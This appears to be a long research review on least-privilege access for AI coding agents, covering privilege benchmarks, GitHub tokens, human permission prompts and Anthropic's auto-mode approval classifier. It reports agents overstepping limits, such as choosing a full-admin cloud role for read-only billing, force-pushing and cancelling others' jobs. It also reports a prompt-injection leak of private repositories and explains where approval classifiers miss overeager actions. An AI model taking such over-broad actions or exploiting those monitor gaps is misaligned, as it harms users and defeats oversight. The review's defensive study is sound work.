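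| Task | Kind of request | Failure rates across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | Clear about the access needed | 3.3–16.7% |
| Choosing a skill | Wording that implies a wider scope than needed | 75.3–87.3% |
| Choosing a skill | Verbs with several meanings | 33.3–61.9% |
| Choosing tools | Clear about the access needed | 4.5–50.9% |
| Choosing tools | A broader tool needs fewer details | 75.0–97.8% |
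| Choosing tools | Near the limit in the skill's document | 71.1–96.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice. They argue that software outside the model should enforce the limits, since a model can read a restriction and still choose a tool that breaks it.

The direction of these results is believable, but the rates are probably too high, especially for tools. A model fails the tool task if it lists any tool outside the one set that the benchmark labels minimal, so an extra read-only call, such as listing the folders before searching one, counts as over-privileged. In the shopping domain, none of the ten models matched the labelled set in more than 2.2% of requests. The models are very different from each other, so their shared failure is some reason to doubt the labels. Two authors checked a sample of 200 requests and agreed on 193, but they were checking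 their own benchmark. Xu's work on the Microsoft tables also showed that a task can have more than one smallest grant.

Failures include empty and unreadable answers as well as overly broad choices. When choosing a skill, GPT-5.5 failed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (51.2% of the time versus 35.5%) but picked a broader skill than needed slightly less often. Averaged over the three domains, GPT-5.5 picked a broader skill in 30.5% of requests and gave no usable answer in another 20.7%, while all of Claude's failures were broader choices.

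Claude 4.6 Sonnet made an over-privileged choice in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench scenarios but failed 40.3% of the skill choices in FORTIS, each time by choosing a broader skill than it needed. The designs of the tests explain at least part of the gap. For ToolPrivBench, Yang and colleagues described the tools neutrally and made the requests specific. Many FORTIS requests are vague, and the broadest email skill is advertised as able to organise email in bulk "with fewer parameters". A low rate on ToolPrivBench is therefore weak evidence that an agent will write a narrow policy when the request is vague and the narrow policy takes more work.

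### Broad access that the platform supplies

Sometimes the agent has no narrow option because someone gave it a broad credential before the task began. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) considers a coding assistant that connects to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools. The assistant uses a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub credential. If the token has the `repo` scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools and access to that repository alone.

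Attackers can exploit the extra access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Invariant Labs, in which an attacker's text in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have stopped the attack, whatever the agent did.

In 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and specific permissions. Classic tokens can reach everything the user can reach and may never expire (GitHub, 2022). GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens whenever possible, but lists tasks for which they do not work, including contributing to a public repository as a non-member and accessing several organisations at once. A developer who does such work needs a classic token for it, and may well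 give the same token to an agent.

Documentation doesn't always help developers limit access. In the setup instructions for its MCP server, GitHub advises users to grant only necessary permissions but lists the `repo` scope first among the minimum scopes. A developer who follows these instructions with a classic token gives the agent all the repository access in the example.

Hiding tools from the agent is a partial fix. Since January 2026, according to GitHub (2026), the server has checked a classic token's scopes and hidden the tools they do not cover. This does little for a token with the repo scope, which covers most repository work. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses the calls the token does not allow. An agent with a fine-grained token, the safer kind, may therefore see more tools it can't use and meet more refusals. ToolPrivBench does not test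 how agents react to such refusals, because its design excludes errors such as "permission denied".

A user can also restrict the server to named tools. GitHub (2025) gives an example with two, one for reading files and one for reading issues. This restriction roughly fits the summary of open issues and would prevent a careless write through the server. However, it does not change the token, so a coding agent with a shell could read the token from a settings file and send GitHub a request directly, with all the access the token allows.

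### Broad choices in real systems

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. The approval classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the role and blocked the action.

The words "read-only" and "billing" are both clear, so vague wording can't explain why Claude chose the administrator role. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice or mention an earlier error that might have pushed the agent towards a stronger role. An administrator can read the bills, so the role would have seemed suitable if the agent checked only for that. The case is one of three that Anthropic selected for an article promoting the classifier. It shows that an agent can make this mistake even when the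 request is clear, but not how often this happens.

The evidence on finished applications is weaker. Yang and colleagues mention developers' reports that applications built largely by agents often go live with serious faults. They cite a Reddit post whose writer claims to have audited four start-ups and found critical problems in all of them. The reported faults include back-end access rules that allow too much and storage settings that expose users' private uploads. Yang and colleagues rightly call these reports anecdotal, because a post like this doesn't establish whether the agent wrote the faulty rule, whether the developer asked for it, or how often people make the same mistake without an agent.

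An agent that works by testing and fixing is still likely to write open access rules. Suppose the retailer's agent builds a web page that shows shop managers their sales. A rule that lets each manager read only their own shop's rows has to match the login system and the database exactly, and it may produce several errors before it works. A rule that lets anyone read the table works the first time. Managers see the right page under both rules, so the agent also needs to test that the database refuses a stranger's request for the data.

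### Telling the agent to prefer narrow access

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the agent's instructions. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the least privileged tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. Over-privileged tool use fell in the three small models they tested, but the instruction lost much of its effect once the narrow tools began to return errors, which is when it is most needed.

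When Tu and Tu ran the benchmark on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, adding a least-privilege instruction lowered the rate from 45.2% to 41.2%. On their own terminal tasks, removing the least-privilege wording from the untrained model's prompt only slightly reduced the share of runs that succeeded safely, from 61.65% to 60.92%. So an instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it isn't enough on its own.

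Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it careful with access. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse dangerous tasks. It reduced one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a second model, harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This isn't very surprising, because the method trains models to recognise harmful requests, and a request such as enrolling a student is harmless even if the agent uses more access than it needs to carry it out.

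### Training that rewards the narrower choice

Training can reward the narrower choice directly. Yang and colleagues first showed their models 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares the tools' access and stays with the narrow ones. They then let the models practise on new scenarios with this basic reward:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
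| Tried every narrow tool first, but did not finish with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a broader tool before trying every narrow one | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Under this reward, a model scores lower for finishing the task with an early administrator override than for not finishing it. After training, Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use rate on ToolPrivBench fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller model that reasons at length before acting had a rate of 18.9%. The three trained models kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and tool choice.

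The practice scenarios were separate from the test scenarios, but in both, a narrow tool fails on the first call and works on the second. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning to retry the tool, without learning anything about access. Retrying would help with brief faults, but in a longer outage the second call fails too, and the model then has to decide whether to wait, report the problem or use the override.

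The terminal study gives a better idea of how far such training carries over. Its trained model stayed within a task's limits almost all the time on the study's own tasks, but on ToolPrivBench it did no better than before. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the situations in ToolPrivBench and half repeated from the original training. The table compares the results on ToolPrivBench with those of the other training method:

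| Model | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Training by Yang and colleagues | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Instruction only | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Training on terminal tasks | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Training on terminal tasks, with the instruction | 45.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Training on terminal tasks and 400 more | 45.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Training on terminal tasks and 400 more, with the instruction | 45.2% | 26.7% |

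Training and instructions worked better together. The instruction lowered the rate by 4 percentage points in the untrained model and by more than 11 in the model with both rounds of training. That model also completed more of the benchmark's tasks than it had before the extra round, so it didn't lower its rate by doing less.

The small models started with high rates of over-privileged choices, and even the best of these results leaves such a choice in roughly one scenario in five. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a much lower rate with no special instruction, so a company choosing an agent today would probably gain more from picking a different model than from retraining a small one. Training also has to cover the situations the agent will meet, because a model trained on file commands may be no more careful when it chooses a cloud role.

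### Narrower defaults

A narrower credential limits the damage even when the agent chooses badly. If a token can only read one repository, GitHub refuses every attempt to write with it, so the agent's preference for broad tools matters much less. Some platforms now set similar limits by default. In GitHub's system for automated agent workflows, the agent's tools can read the current repository and public ones, but the user must set up extra authentication before they can read other private repositories. With a classic token, the user has to act to narrow the access instead.

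Narrow access becomes inconvenient when the task changes. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an assistant that summarises issues today may have to fix a failing build tomorrow, which requires permission to write code, and may later need access to a different repository. A developer who has to create a new token each time may eventually create one that covers everything. Narrow defaults suit a nightly job better because its task stays the same, so its role has to be set up correctly only once.

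For agents whose tasks do change, Parkinson and colleagues propose putting a price on each permission. The agent would start with little access and pay for more from a limited budget, with higher prices for more powerful permissions. In their illustrative example, reading a repository's code costs 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing costs 12. An agent that reads the code first, asks for write access only once it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions when finished spends 93 units. Taking both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost 240. Agents may ignore the prices, or save units by leaving the work unfinished. They suggest testing this with ToolPrivBench, using one group of agents that only sees the prices and another that also loses its extra access when the budget runs out.

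## Human review before access is granted

Narrower defaults reduce the number of risky grants, but somebody still has to decide on the rest. The nightly job needs a new identity with access to two folders and a decryption key. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the developer a permission prompt before it grants that access. The prompt may be the developer's last chance to reject a request that is too broad.

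### What the reviewer has to judge

A reviewer needs to know which identity gets the access, what it may do and to which resources, and when the access ends. The reviewer then has to judge whether the task needs the access and whether anyone could undo the damage from a mistake. Suppose the retailer uses AWS and the agent asks to run this command:

`aws iam attach-role-policy --role-name batch-jobs --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AmazonS3FullAccess`

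A developer who knows AWS will see from the command that a role called batch-jobs would get full access to the company's storage. The command doesn't show that four other jobs use the same role, that the storage includes payroll files, or that the grant has no end date. It also doesn't grant access to the decryption key, so the job would fail and the agent would soon ask for more access.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Poor request | Better request |
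|---|---|---|
| Who gets the access | The role batch-jobs | A new identity that only the nightly sales report uses |
| To what | Full access to storage | List and read files in the sales folder, decrypt them with the sales key, write to the report folder |
| For how long | Not stated | Until the team retires the report, with a new short-lived token for each run |
| Why the task needs it | "Required for the sales report" | The line of the script that uses each permission |
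| What the team could undo | Not stated | It could delete the identity and restore overwritten reports from backups, but could not recall sales data that somebody had copied |

The agent could write most of the better request using information it already has. IAM Policy Autopilot, for instance, records the line of code that led to each permission. The reasons would still come from the agent making the request, so the reviewer should be able to open the script and check them.

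### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

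The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. The approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a refusal from either the classifier or the testers had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The gain is small because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

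Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The likely cause is *approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been working faster, or may have been less careful from the start.

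Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Some testers probably didn't understand the command, and others may have clicked approve without reading it.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and published it in an article promoting the classifier. The article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obviously dangerous they were or whether any of them granted access. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A developer logged in to a company's live account would probably check the commands more carefully.

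On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. A clearly dangerous command should also be easier to spot than an over-broad grant, which can look like ordinary set-up work. The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how an administrator would review a policy for their own company, but it is strong evidence against relying on a developer to notice a bad command during other work.

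### What approval rates show

Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and a reviewer who never reads approves 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users click through them by reflex. The tester study supports that suspicion much better than the 97% approval rate does, because it measured what people did with commands they should have refused.

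The comparison with plans also needs care, since Anthropic doesn't break the rejections down by reason, and a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have just remembered a requirement. The figure still shows that developers are willing to disagree with the agent when they understand what it proposes. If the plan for the nightly job includes the sentence "run under the shared batch-jobs role with full storage access", the developer can object before the agent has built anything.

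### Approvals that outlast the prompt

Many users set up *standing approvals*, which are saved rules that let later actions of the same kind run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run anything, which is nearly the same in practice. It is unclear from the article whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule, so the share of all users with a very broad rule is either about 48% or about 24%.

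Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

A developer who saves a rule letting an agent run any Python command without approval probably wants to avoid prompts about tests. But a Python program can also contact the cloud provider and change a role's permissions. If the agent runs a script months later that gives the nightly job full storage access, the rule allows it without the developer seeing the script. Auto mode suspends rules this broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

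The approval rules that an agent's harness offers to save can make this worse. In a test described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), Codex had to replace one word in one file. It wrapped the edit in a script with error checks, then offered to stop asking before running `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit. Other suggested rules were so specific to one long command that they would never apply again.

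Standing approvals also tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They argue that each "always allow" click expands the agent's permissions, and that the products have no systematic way to narrow them again.

They nevertheless say that approval prompts provide a strong security guarantee, because every sensitive action has to wait for a person's consent. This seems too generous in light of the tester study, which Anthropic published later. A prompt guarantees only that someone clicked to approve the request, and that person may not have understood it.

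### What developers say about their own reviewing

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of it, and shipped it once it passed a test.

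The respondents were more selective about the kind of access:

| Kind of request | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access with a clearly bounded scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Writing, deleting or gaining privileges | Check more carefully | 76.6% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
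| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Full administrator rights on the machine | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These are sensible rules of thumb, but they can conflict. Nearly everyone is more willing to grant read-only access, but such access can still expose sensitive data, such as passwords stored in a file. The nightly job has read-only access to the sales folder, where the files may contain customers' names and purchases, which most respondents would never let an agent see. A developer might approve "read-only access to storage" but refuse "read customer purchase records", although both describe the same permission.

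The answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of people have become less careful. The testers in Anthropic's study were different people in a different setting, but the gap between the 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% who caught a dangerous command suggests that some careful readers would still miss one.

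Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

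Developers were most careful about access to secrets and other sensitive files, but even then 21% often approved it without looking closely. For access to the internet and outside services, 36% did.

Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have made developers both more aware of incidents and more careless. This gives companies little reason to expect that warning developers about recent accidents will make them review more carefully.

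Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were less likely to approve without scrutiny access to secrets or personal data, changes to infrastructure, and destructive or privileged commands. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply be the ones who both read diffs and scrutinize requests. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a developer something concrete to check before approving.

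### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failed user review was a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had arranged for actions to run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A few reports involved both.

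In most of these cases the prompt never appeared, so clearer wording would have made no difference at that point. It might have helped earlier, since Zhong and colleagues argue that users switch prompts off because there are too many and they explain too little. One of their examples is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A developer could read that prompt carefully and still not know whether the script opens a credential.

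Among cases where the reports made the outcome clear, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. Leaks of secrets, which restoring a backup can't undo, made up 17% of the harmful operations.

Because these are public complaints, they can't show how common such accidents are. They also can't show how often review works, since someone whose careful review prevented an accident had little reason to post about it. The collection covers files on the user's machine, not permissions in a cloud account, where a mistake may take longer to notice.

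### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly during a task, they might do better by setting rules before it starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an everyday assistant that handled email, travel and purchases, not a coding agent.

All participants watched the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the required actions and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing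 information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that the person approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action. The difference between the rule writers and the group with the model was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

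The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 of them, which sent the decision back to a prompt. They then approved most of the overreach when it came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 by hand. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they couldn't have known when they set the rule that "never" would block only overreach.

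It is less clear why this group approved such a large share of its prompts. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who may have been more permissive to begin with. Writing rules might also have given people a false sense that the limits were already in place, but all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

The experiment was small, with no real money or data at stake. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. Developers might write better rules, and software allows much more specific ones than "deleting things". A retailer could forbid the agent from changing access to any folder except the two for the sales report. An "ask" rule for every change of access would leave the company relying on the same prompts as before.

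### Making review more effective

The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study is a good reason to show people fewer prompts. However, the rule-writers in Yan's experiment saw fewer prompts than people who reviewed each action, and they approved more of the overreach. Much depends on how a team reduces the prompts, because standing approvals for broad commands also remove the check, while a sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary.

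Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes for review at the end of the session and interrupts the user only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way. Codex, which uses a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. A script answered the prompts in these tests, so the results don't show whether people pay more attention to prompts when there are fewer of them.

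Prompts should also describe what an action would do. When a project's build command secretly tries to read the user's login key, an ordinary prompt shows only the build command. The file system by Zhong and colleagues pauses the command when it tries to open the key file and prompts the user to allow or deny the read, which is a much easier decision. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether the user could reverse the action, and how.

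The best evidence for showing reviewers a command's effects comes from a test in which the reviewer was a model rather than a person. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a tool that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what the command did, and gives the approving model a short report. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

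In a test of 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was safe, so its lower harm rate did not come from blocking everything.

No one has tested whether people would improve as much. One hint comes from Yan's experiment, where people who had to approve each action saw plain descriptions of its consequences and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. That is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the participants, tasks and dangers differed so much that the wording may explain little of the gap.

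Caper's approach also doesn't transfer directly to cloud permissions, because it undoes local changes and can't undo anything that has already left the isolated copy. Running the command that grants the nightly job its access would create real access, even from the isolated copy. The harness would have to determine the grant's effect before running the command, for example by listing what the job's identity could reach before and after the change.

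A team can avoid many mid-task decisions by reviewing the plan and then the policy file. The plan for the nightly job would name the identity, the folders and the key, and a colleague would later compare it with the policy diff. Keeping the policy separate from the rest of the agent's work helps, because a new line that opens the payroll folder is easy to miss among hundreds of lines of reporting code. In the survey of 203 developers, 55% said large or multi-file changes were difficult to review. The evidence for this practice is indirect. It consists of the number of plans that users reject and the greater care of developers who read diffs, and neither shows that reviewers catch more over-broad policies this way.

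Access that will last for months justifies a second reviewer, because a day's delay costs little and a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Half of the developers in the same survey said they already require additional human review for high-risk changes. None of these studies measured how much a second person adds, but simple arithmetic suggests that it may be disappointing. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will catch

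1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

or about a quarter. Two colleagues who skim the same command will probably do worse, since they are likely to miss the same things. Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves is compatible with the tester study if the reviewer has time, a clear request and some knowledge of what the access would open. For the nightly job, the person responsible for the sales data would probably be a better second reviewer than another developer on the same project, because they are more likely to know what else is in the storage.

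## Automated approval in place of a person

A second model can check an agent's actions without getting tired or interrupting anyone. Claude Code's auto mode uses an approval classifier for this, and OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates, but an independent test of auto mode found much higher ones.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each action through a fixed order of checks. Anthropic describes the order in its documentation, and Anthropic explained the classifier's two stages in a March 2026 engineering post:

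1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a permission prompt.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. The second answer decides.
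5. If that answer is also to block, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

For the nightly job, the agent can read the project's files and write the reporting script without going through the classifier. A command that creates the job's identity does go to the classifier. If the classifier returns no answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

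The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and withholds the output of the agent's commands because it may contain text from an attacker. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching *overeager actions*, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorized.

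The drawback is that the classifier may lack information the agent has. Suppose the agent lists the retailer's roles and finds that four other jobs share the batch-jobs role. The classifier doesn't receive that list, so it has to judge a change to the role using only the command and the developer's request, much like a person looking at a bare permission prompt.

### Credentials and permission changes

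The classifier's default rules cover most of the access decisions in setting up the nightly job:

| What the agent tries to do | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Read a storage key from the project's .env file and send it to the storage service | Allow |
| Print that key in the conversation or copy it into a file | Block |
| Search the machine's stored credentials for a key that works, as Anthropic's own agents have done | Block |
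| Attach a policy to the job's role | Block |
| Merge the policy file before a person has approved it | Block |
| Disable a test that checks who can read the sales data | Block |
| Change the agent's own permission settings | Block |

A user can clear many blocks by approving the action in the conversation. According to Anthropic, the message must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. "You can change permissions" is probably too vague, but "attach the sales-read policy to the nightly-report role" would probably be enough. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

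These rules concern whether the user authorized an action, not whether the access is as narrow as it could be. In the Anthropic case, the request was for read-only billing access, which gave the classifier a limit to check the role against. The developer's request for a sales report sets no such limit. If the developer explicitly asks the agent to give the job full storage access, the classifier may well allow it, because the action matches the request.

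Users can also state limits, such as "don't touch the payroll folder", and the classifier blocks actions that would cross them. But Claude Code doesn't save these limits as rules, so one can disappear when a long conversation is shortened to fit the model's memory. Anthropic recommends a permanent deny rule for anything that must never happen.

### The error rates from March 2026

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. When Anthropic introduced auto mode on 25 March 2026, it reported results on three test sets:

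| Test set | Rate measured | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick stage catches more of the dangerous actions but blocks about one harmless action in twelve, which would make long tasks tiresome. The slower stage removes most of those unnecessary blocks but lets a few more of the dangerous actions through.

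The 17% represents about 9 of only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also find harder to catch. The 10,000 ordinary actions also came from Anthropic's employees, who may phrase requests and organise projects differently from other developers.

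In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user hadn't asked to overwrite anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

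This kind of mistake matters a great deal for access, because a request often implies some access without specifying how much. The developer who asks for a nightly report has agreed to let the job read sales files. A classifier could identify full storage access as risky and still treat the request as consent to it. The documentation addresses this problem by requiring specific approval, but the classifier still has to apply that requirement correctly.

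### Ten thousand actions

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The 20 is an assumption, since Anthropic's figures don't show how common dangerous actions are. With the March rates for both stages:

dangerous actions let through: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4, or about 3

dangerous actions stopped: 20 − 3.4 = 16.6, or about 17

harmless actions blocked: 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9, or about 40

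The classifier would block about 57 actions, roughly 70% of them harmless. These mistaken blocks are less disruptive than they sound, because the agent can usually find another way to do the work, and the user may not notice. With the quick stage alone, the classifier would let through only about one dangerous action, but it would block nearly 850 harmless ones.

The calculation is only an illustration because it combines rates from different test sets. Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary work and false negatives on a hand-picked set of overeager actions. A company whose agents mostly edit web pages could have fewer than 20 dangerous actions in 10,000, and one whose agents manage servers could have many more. The 3 that get through could be trivial, or one of them could grant access to the payroll folder.

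The example also shows why a count of blocks is weak evidence that a classifier works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a classifier denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block:

1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 0.095

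The Gusto figure would only be informative if somebody checked how many of the denied actions were dangerous.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact target is not (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). They built a benchmark, AmPermBench, with 128 prompts about four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many items they might cover, and whether they concern production systems.

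In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster has several jobs with similar names, and some are not the user's to cancel. A fixed answer key lists which jobs the agent may cancel and which it must leave alone.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The results were poor:

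| Actions | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorized actions and 19.8% of the authorized ones, so a block on these requests gave almost no indication that the agent had exceeded its authority. The study's counting method may partly explain this result. After some blocks, the agent retried the same work in smaller pieces, and each authorized piece that was blocked counted as another false positive.

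The classifier was stricter on production systems than on low-risk ones, but not more accurate. It let through 74.7% of unauthorized actions on production systems, compared with 88.1% on low-risk systems, but it also blocked 34.8% of authorized actions, compared with 9.2%.

Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with all the checks off. The difference is four tasks, and each setting was run once, so it could easily be due to chance.

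### Why the two false-negative rates differ

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different requests. Anthropic's set contains overeager actions from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other. A reviewer often needs to know who owns a job to tell them apart, but the classifier doesn't receive the command output that contains this information. The authorized actions also look much like the unauthorized ones, which helps explain the high false-positive rate. Most of the ordinary actions in Anthropic's set are probably well within what the user allowed.

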